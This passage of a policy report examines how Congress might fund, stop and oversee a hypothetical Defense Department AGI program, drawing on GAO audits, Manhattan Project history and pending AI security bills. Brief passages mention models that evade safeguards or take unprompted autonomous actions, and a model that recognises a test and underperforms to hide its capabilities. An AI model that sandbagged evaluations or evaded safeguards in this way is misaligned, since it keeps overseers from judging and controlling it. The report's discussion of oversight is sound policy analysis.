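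In an AGI program, this problem would mostly affect supporting work, such as testing, that DOD awards through consortia. Congress might want to know whether the company testing a model also depends on the model's developer for business.

### What GAO recommended and what DOD did

GAO's audits since 2021 have found related problems, and DOD has agreed to fix them each time. In July 2021 GAO recommended that DOD track which consortium members do the work. The General Services Administration, which runs the procurement database, added fields for this in June 2022, and GAO counted the recommendation as implemented. The 395 mislabeled records came after that. The new fields helped, since most records are now correct, but some officials' agreements prevented them from filling the fields in.

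The September 2022 audit made six more recommendations. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD still has work to do on OTA transparency, per GAO*, GAO wanted DOD to track the dollars going to each consortium. Until DOD had a system for this, officials were to report the amounts by hand so that DOD could publish them. GAO also wanted DOD to share advice with its contracting staff on paying managers and on when to create a new consortium.

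In 2025 GAO made two recommendations:

1. DOD should systematically track FAR production contracts awarded under the follow-on authority.
2. DOD should report fully and accurately which consortium members work on each project.

DOD agreed with both. By the time of the audit, it had restored the missing field to its annual request and given officials more guidance on filling it in. GAO said it was too early to know whether the next report would be more accurate. These changes should reduce careless mistakes, but Congress still depends on a form that busy officials complete once a year.

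The Senate committee has proposed publishing OT projects on the government's spending website. If the website draws on a record that names the consortium's manager, the public will see the same wrong name that Congress sees now.

### How the Manhattan Project kept its money secret

Congress was told much less about the original Manhattan Project than it would be under any of these laws. When the Army took over the work in 1942, it paid for it largely with money that Congress had already approved for the war. Much of this money came from two broad accounts, neither of which mentioned an atomic bomb. One was for the Army's engineers, and the other, called "Expediting Production", was mainly for expanding war industry.

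Congress did not vote on whether to start the Manhattan Project. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was leading an investigation of war spending, asked about it and stopped when Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him it was secret. By then the Army was building enormous plants in Tennessee and Washington State.

In February 1944 the Manhattan Project needed more money than the Army could easily find in existing accounts. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, and the head of wartime research, Vannevar Bush, met the three leaders of the House, Sam Rayburn, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. The leaders agreed to get the money approved without explaining it to their colleagues. Four senators, Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, were told about the project that June. Almost everyone else in Congress voted for the money without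 knowing what it would buy.

Some members grew suspicious as the sums increased. Representative Albert Engel threatened to bring up the spending on the House floor. In May 1945, two months before the first test of the bomb, the Army took him and four other members of the Appropriations Committee to see the plants in Tennessee.

The contracts relied on the First War Powers Act of December 1941, which let the president authorize departments to bypass the usual contracting laws if this would help the war effort. The Army could choose a company and negotiate with it directly, without competition. The Act still banned fees set as a percentage of costs, which would have rewarded companies for spending more. DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium plant in Washington State, accepted a fee of one dollar, and the government reimbursed its costs and took on the financial risk.

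This was broader than today's OT authority, which requires competition where practicable and applies only to certain kinds of work. The Commission invokes the Manhattan Project in its recommendation but does not propose a law like the First War Powers Act.

#### What secrecy gained and cost

Secrecy helped keep the Manhattan Project from Germany and Japan and let the Army make large decisions quickly. Nobody knew which method of producing bomb material would work, so the Army paid for several at once. That approach would have been hard to defend in open hearings, where each failure could have become an argument for cutting the budget.

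But keeping lawmakers uninformed was not enough to protect the most important secrets. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project sent home detailed information about the bomb.

It also meant that few outsiders could judge whether the project was worth its cost. Roosevelt approved a program expected to cost about $400 million in late 1942, and by the end of 1945 the government had spent about $1.9 billion. In March 1945 James Byrnes, one of the president's closest advisers, warned him that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of success, and suggested that scientists from outside the project review it. By then American investigators had also found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Congress could not debate whether that changed the case for continuing, because most members did not know about the project.

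GAO did audit spending at the project's own sites, and the head of GAO told senators in 1946 that he had found it remarkably clean. That counts in the project's favor, but an audit can show that the Army paid honest bills without showing that it was building the right thing.

The Manhattan Project's success makes its secret funding look better than it probably was. If the bomb had failed, a few congressional leaders would have had to explain why they had helped spend $1.9 billion without telling the rest of Congress. An AGI program would start with at least as much technical uncertainty, and without a world war to justify the secrecy.

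A government AGI program would also be harder to hide. AI developers announce their models and raise money from investors, and a large data center is visible from the air and to the local power company. The budget would be easier to hide than the buildings, particularly if Congress provided money without the usual tables tying it to individual programs, as it did in the 2025 reconciliation law.

If DOD ran an AGI program as a special access program, which has tighter secrecy than ordinary classified work, Congress would learn of it sooner than it learned of the Manhattan Project. Under section 119 of title 10, DOD must normally notify the defense committees 30 days before it starts such a program. The secretary of defense can withhold sensitive details from the regular reports, but must then give them to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. The most sensitive facts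 might therefore still go to only a few members.

### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In the fall of 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would make AI companies disclose more about themselves. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent 2026), the bill would apply to companies with DOD AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions.

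DOD would have 180 days to write the regulations. The companies would then have to:

- describe their security practices and say who has access to their model weights and training
- certify at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate and complete
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering them
- report serious flaws or worrying behavior in a model within seven days of finding that the problem is material

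They would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions. The existing OT reporting laws do not require any information about how a model behaves. Gillibrand told Vincent that DOD was moving toward deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks stressed foreign attempts to steal the technology.

The seven-day deadline starts only when someone concludes that the problem is material, and a developer under pressure to deliver could take weeks to decide that about a model that had behaved strangely in testing. The 72-hour rule is firmer for a theft, which is easier to recognize once someone discovers it.

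The $100 million threshold could also be read as referring to either an agreement's ceiling or the money DOD has committed. Each of the four 2025 agreements would qualify under the first reading, but under the second, a company could work inside classified networks for a long time before the rules applied to it.

Two related proposals from June 2026 are easy to confuse with this one. One is the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), which Gillibrand introduced alone and the Senate referred to the Armed Services Committee. The other is Representative Ronny Jackson's amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would direct DOD to publish voluntary security guidance for companies.

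| Proposal | Duty on companies | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Regular certifications and incident reports | DOD |
| S. 4656 | Incident reports within 72 hours or seven days | DOD, which tells the armed services committees within seven days |
| Jackson amendment | None | Congress gets a DOD report by July 1, 2028 |

Going by PolicyRisk's summary, S. 4656 would do the most of the three to inform Congress of individual incidents. The Jackson amendment would give lawmakers a general assessment of the risks, but two years is a long wait when companies release new models every few months.

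The Banks-Gillibrand bill was still a proposal when Vincent wrote about it on October 8. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes Banks's reporting language as part of the annual defense authorization bill, so Congress may also be considering it as part of that bill. By early December there was no public sign that Congress had enacted it in either form.

Even if the bill passes, Congress would learn little from it about what an AGI program costs. The bill covers companies' security and the behavior of their models, and the companies would report to DOD. A developer could be two years late and $3 billion over budget and still truthfully certify every 90 days that its security information was complete.

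## Drafting the funding law: a worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose Congress creates an AGI program at DOD and gives it $100 billion over five years, starting in fiscal year 2028.

| Purpose | Each year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | $11 billion | $55 billion |
| Model development | $6 billion | $30 billion |
| Security | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Independent testing | $1 billion | $5 billion |
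| Total | $20 billion | $100 billion |

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each used about 0.4 percent of the country's yearly output, or roughly $100 billion a year today. This program would spend a fifth of that. If a large data center costs $40 billion, the computing budget would pay for one and part of a second.

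### Stopping after two years

In the summer of 2029, near the end of the program's second year, majorities in the House and Senate decide to stop it. By the end of that year the agency will have spent $40 billion, with $60 billion still to come. If the agency has signed multiyear contracts, their combined cancellation ceiling is $12 billion, and in this example the government would owe all of it. The example leaves out ordinary termination costs, such as payment for half-finished work.

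| Money | Contracts | What Congress has to do | How much Congress keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | Annual | Withhold the 2030 money | $60 billion |
| Annual | Multiyear | Withhold the 2030 money | $48 billion |
| Advance appropriations | Annual | Pass a rescission | $60 billion, or nothing if a veto stands |
| Advance appropriations | Multiyear | Pass a rescission | $48 billion, or nothing if a veto stands |

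With annual money, Congress can stop the program by leaving it out of the 2030 spending bill. DOD would then owe nothing for the later years if it had signed annual contracts, but $12 billion if it had signed multiyear contracts. It would already have spent the program's money, so it would have to take the $12 billion from other purchases or ask Congress for it.

With advance appropriations, the result depends on whether a rescission survives a veto. A new president will have taken office that January, so nobody drafting the law in 2027 could know whether advance appropriations would protect the program.

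In this example, the way Congress provides the money matters more than the length of the contracts. Multiyear contracts reduce the amount Congress still controls by $12 billion, while advance appropriations can reduce it by the full $60 billion.

A rescission also has to pass before DOD commits the money. The next $20 billion becomes available on October 1, 2029, and DOD could sign contracts for all of it that month. If it did, a rescission that became law in January 2030 might recover only $40 billion under annual contracts.

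The cancellation ceiling can also change whether stopping makes sense. Suppose lawmakers think the remaining work is worth $50 billion. Stopping would save $60 billion without the ceiling but only $48 billion with it, so the ceiling would give them a financial reason to finish work that costs more than it is worth.

In return, the government might get lower prices. If it saved the 2 to 8 percent that DOD's cost analysts estimated for aircraft, it would save $1.1 billion to $4.4 billion on the whole $55 billion computing budget. But if Congress stopped after two years, the government would have received only two-fifths of those savings and would owe $12 billion.

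For total savings of *S* billion dollars, multiyear contracts pay off on average only if the chance of stopping after year two is below *S* ÷ (12 + 0.6*S*). This threshold is about 9 percent at the low end of the savings and 30 percent at the high end. For a program this uncertain, the real chance could easily be above 30 percent.

### If the work runs under OT agreements

If DOD instead signs new OT agreements each year, the results are the same as with annual contracts. Congress keeps $60 billion with annual money, and either $60 billion or nothing with advance appropriations.

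The multiyear statute's rules on cancellation ceilings do not cover OT agreements, but the parties can negotiate an exit payment. If DOD had promised to pay $3 billion if the work ended early, Congress would keep $57 billion. The Antideficiency Act would require DOD to have money available for that promise, but Congress would not automatically get the notice it receives about a large cancellation ceiling in a multiyear contract.

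Only part of the program, most likely model development at $6 billion a year, would fit under other transaction agreements. DOD could split that work into 12 prototype agreements, each just small enough to avoid advance notice to Congress.

If the program stops early, the chips and buildings the government owns will still have some value. But the program would also have spent $12 billion on models, and a half-trained model may belong to the developer.

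The funding law could require developers to give DOD a working copy of the model, including its weights, at the end of each year. Developers would probably resist or charge more, and DOD would have to protect the copy from theft. Without such a clause, the government could end up without the model it paid to develop if Congress ended the program.

### Which purchases get multiyear authority

Congress could reduce the $12 billion exposure by limiting which purchases can have multiyear contracts. The law might allow them only for power and cooling equipment, whose designs change slowly. If DOD spent $10 billion of the computing budget on this equipment and the ceiling shrank in proportion, the government would owe about $2.2 billion and Congress would keep $57.8 billion.

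Such a narrow law would give companies little reason to build secure data centers. To encourage them, Congress could also authorize long contracts for specific sites, stating the size and maximum cost of each. This would take more work than granting broad authority, but lawmakers would know what they were committing to.

Quantities are harder to settle, because nobody in 2027 will know how many chips the program will need in 2031. The multiyear statute, as the Congressional Research Service reproduced it in 2024, lets the secretary of defense seek priced options for varying the quantity. DOD could commit to 50,000 chips a year and keep an option on another 50,000 at an agreed price. The supplier would probably charge for holding the price, but DOD would not have to commit to chips it might never need.

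### A cap on cancellation costs

DOD has to tell Congress about large cancellation ceilings, but the multiyear statute doesn't limit their total. The funding law could cap that total for the whole program. With a $5 billion cap, Congress would keep at least $55 billion if it withheld the money after year two.

Before DOD signs a multiyear contract above $500 million, it already has to report how much of its procurement budget such contracts commit. The same report could show how close the program is to its limit.

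A low limit could make the contracts less useful. The Congressional Research Service points out that a contractor with little or no cancellation protection may be less confident that the orders will come, and so may invest less. The government would then save less, especially on equipment that has no other buyers.

Congress could also make DOD set the money aside, as civilian agencies must do for termination costs, so that a cancellation would not take money from unrelated programs. But reserving $12 billion would mean doing $12 billion less work or raising the program's budget to $112 billion. If the ceiling fell by $4 billion a year as the companies recovered their investment, DOD could release $4 billion of the reserve each year.

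### Releasing the later money

Congress could appropriate the full $100 billion at the start but hold back the last $60 billion until it votes again or the program meets a milestone. This is probably the most important choice in the law, because it determines who has to act for the program to continue.

The law could require a second vote by keeping the $60 billion unavailable until Congress passed another law in 2029. The program would then be about as easy to stop as one with annual funding. Stopping it would let Congress keep $60 billion, or $48 billion if DOD had signed multiyear contracts that ran past the vote. Companies would still have more certainty than under annual funding, because they would face one vote instead of three.

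Congress cannot leave the decision to a single chamber or committee. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can overrule an executive decision only by passing a bill in both chambers and sending it to the president.

Congress might fail to vote on time for unrelated reasons, as it often does with the budget. The law could set a fast-track procedure that requires both chambers to vote by July 1, 2029, with no amendments or filibuster. Alternatively, it could release the money automatically unless Congress passed another law to stop the release. That would protect the program from delay, but the president could veto that law, so opponents would have little more power than they have with a rescission.

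Lawmakers would also need to understand what they were voting on. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, argues that Congress is unprepared to legislate on AI and should quickly create a bipartisan commission with public and private members. Precedents include the commission on the September 11 attacks. The AI commission could help write the funding law. For the 2029 vote, lawmakers would need recent test results, so the law could require the independent testers to report directly to Congress 60 days before the vote.

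**A certified milestone.** The law could release the money when an official certified that the program had met a target. For 2029, that might mean running a data center at its planned capacity and training a model that passed agreed tests. A late budget would not delay the money. However, an official who runs the program has a strong interest in certifying success, and after certification, Congress would need a rescission to stop the payments.

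Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, offers the closest published model for an independent decision. Technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use, to a board with binding powers set by Congress. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each of these steps:

- starting the main training run
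- starting the later stages of training
- using the model inside the project
- giving the model more access to data, computing or other systems

One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations, whereas the proposed AGI board could refuse permission.

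The checkpoints in this proposal control what the project can do with a model, but not when it gets money. The law could also tie funding to the checkpoints by releasing the next $20 billion only after the board approves the safety case for the previous model.

This would be difficult in practice. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model might recognize a test and perform badly to hide what it can do. The report also acknowledges that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely.

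If computing bills continued during a 90-day pause, they would come to about $2.7 billion, since the hypothetical program spends $11 billion a year on computing, or about $30 million a day. The contracts should specify who pays, because otherwise DOD and the developer would both have a strong reason to avoid pausing.

Congress could combine the two methods. A vote in 2029 could release the third year's $20 billion, and the board's approval could release each of the last two installments. If the board then refused to release the fourth year's money, $40 billion would stay unspent, with no need for another vote in Congress. The law should cancel unreleased money after a fixed date. Otherwise a president who wanted the program could wait for a chance to appoint new board members.

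### Competition before production

Congress could require a new competition before any follow-on production award, which current law does not.

A new competition would let DOD compare current prices and drop a developer that had fallen behind. But preparing and judging proposals could take months, and competing the work again would be pointless if only one developer still had a suitable model. DOD could keep a rival in the program by paying two developers $3 billion a year each, but each could then afford only half as much training.

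Supporters of a national program disagree about how many efforts the government can afford. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, recommends several parallel "moonshots" in its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025). It argues that these would be affordable because AGI does not depend on hardware alone. But Chessen and Martell wrote that training a single model could cost $100 billion by 2027. If they are right, the hypothetical program's $30 billion for models would not pay for even one without private money.

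DOD could hold a cheaper competition by asking every bidder in 2028 to price the later years as options. It would then have several offers to compare before it depended on one company. But those prices might be poor guesses, since nobody would know exactly what work the later years required.

### Cost data above a set value

The funding law could require certified cost or pricing data from any company that receives more than $100 million a year from the program, overriding the recent exemption for nontraditional contractors. This would cover the main developers but not small firms that test models.

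If the data prevented an overcharge of 1 percent on the model development budget, the government would save $300 million, but the actual effect is unknown.

The main objection to making developers open their books is that one with plenty of private customers might refuse to take part. Congress could waive the requirement when at least two companies offered fixed prices for the same work.

### Naming the recipients

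Congress could require DOD to report every award above $10 million within 30 days and to name the company doing the work, even if the payment went through a consortium manager. A quarterly report could total the payments to each company and compare the program's cost with the original estimate. If the reports also listed the testers' other AI clients, lawmakers could check whether the $5 billion of testing was independent.

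A public list could help foreign spies choose their targets. This is a serious concern for a little-known supplier of security equipment, but a much smaller one for a famous AI developer. DOD could put sensitive names in a classified annex and publish the total for each of the four purposes.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes detailed reports on the models themselves. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, each time computing power rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. The reports would go to the board, chosen executive branch officials and the project's audit and risk teams. A drafter would have to add the congressional committees to that list of recipients.

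According to the same proposal, inspectors general and GAO would help audit the project but probably lack enough technical expertise. The proposal suggests a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for Afghanistan's reconstruction. In the hypothetical program, that office could check the spending and the evidence behind a certified milestone.

### A sunset date

A sunset date ends an agency's authority to start new work. If the date were September 30, 2032, DOD would need another law to sign new agreements after the program's fifth year. The program could not continue by default, so its supporters would have to persuade Congress to renew it.

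Existing contracts could still run past the date. If DOD signed a five-year contract in August 2032, the government might remain committed until 2037. Officials would have reason to sign as much as possible in the final months, so the law should also limit how long those contracts can last.

But Congress would have to choose the date years in advance, and that date might fall in the middle of a useful training run. The law could allow DOD to finish a run that had already begun, but not start a larger one.

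Reporting should continue after the sunset for as long as DOD is still paying the program's bills. The law should also state who keeps the models and equipment when the program ends.

### What the published proposals leave out

Published proposals for a national AGI project deal mainly with its purpose, leadership and safety, and far less with how Congress would control the money.

| Proposal | Funding | Who could stop the work | Reports to Congress | End date |
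|---|---|---|---|---|
| USCC's 2024 recommendation | "Associated funding", with no amount | Not specified | None specified | None |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | New "funding vehicle(s)" and an infrastructure bank | Not specified, but programs answer to the president | None specified | Six months, for a steering committee only |
| Chessen and Martell | Federal funding, with no amount | Not specified | None specified | None |
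| Hastings-Woodhouse | No funding rule among its seven safety features | The board or the president; staff could order a short pause | Through inspectors general and GAO | Not among the seven features |

The USCC recommendation has no cancellation cap, milestone or competition requirement. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a critical commentary, describes the AGI text as "an insertion rather than an integral part of the report". That might explain the lack of detail, though the Commission's other recommendations also leave much of the drafting to Congress.

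The Commission still favors long commitments in other fields. Radio Free Asia reports that the Commission's 2026 recommendations include using long-term purchase commitments and investment support to work with India on reducing American dependence on Chinese drug ingredients. The case for a long commitment is stronger for common medicines because a government can predict its need for them much better than its need for a particular AI model.

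The Special Competitive Studies Project goes further than the Commission on finance by proposing an infrastructure bank that would offer low-interest loans and loan guarantees and buy stakes in companies. The bank could attract private money, but it would also make the program harder to stop. If it guaranteed a $10 billion loan for a data center and the developer failed, the government could owe the lender up to $10 billion even after Congress had ended the program. A drafter who caps cancellation costs should therefore count guarantees toward that cap.

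Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, but argues that its leaders should be able to abandon a rapid push for AGI if they cannot make it safe. Annual appropriations fit that aim better than advance appropriations. With advance appropriations, the agency could still have billions of dollars to spend on other work even if the proposed board refused to allow a training run.

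### The fear of losing the lead

Supporters of a large program could object that every condition gives someone another chance to delay it. The Special Competitive Studies Project warns that "weak and underfunded pilot programs" would let China take the lead over time. In its memo, the group argues that the United States was ahead in model performance in January 2025 but that China was better organized to pursue AGI. It also notes that China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022.

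The general goal has broad support in Congress. At a hearing in June 2026, members of both parties backed keeping the American lead in AI (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). They might not vote for this program, but many would probably take the argument about delay seriously.

The argument is stronger against some conditions than others. A new competition could take months. A required vote could take as long if Congress missed the deadline, and a developer might move its engineers to private work in the meantime. Naming recipients would barely slow the program, because DOD would report the names after signing. A cancellation cap would not delay the program directly, although it might lengthen negotiations. Supporters who care most about speed could accept the reporting rules and the cap but ask for a fast-track vote.

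Some supporters also want more coordination. The Washington Examiner opinion article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* objects that the race toward AGI lacks the kind of central oversight that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had. A single program office could provide that oversight, but it would need clear limits on the agreements it could sign.

Chessen and Martell want American leadership too, but they think a secret military program would undermine it. They point to nuclear power, which in their account caused only 11 deaths in the United States over 70 years but lost public trust partly because people associated it with weapons. They prefer an open, civilian program like Apollo, with money for education, energy and safety research as well as AI development. If they are right about trust, public reporting would help the program.

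### Critics who oppose any AGI program

The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the proposed project entirely. The day after the Commission released its report, Tegmark (2024) wrote that a race to build AGI would be "a suicide race" and that the project was a growing threat to American national security. On this view, better contract terms do not solve the problem and could make it worse by helping a dangerous program win votes.

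Critics of this kind might still support the $15 billion for security and independent testing, since private companies are building powerful AI anyway. They could ask Congress to fund that work separately, so that lawmakers could approve it without the other $85 billion.

They could also seek a ban on using federal money to develop AGI. Congress often uses spending bills to forbid agencies from spending money on a particular purpose. The ban would last only as long as the spending law unless Congress made it permanent. It would need a much clearer definition of AGI than the Commission's, because DOD could otherwise avoid the ban by describing the same training run as an upgrade to its logistics software.
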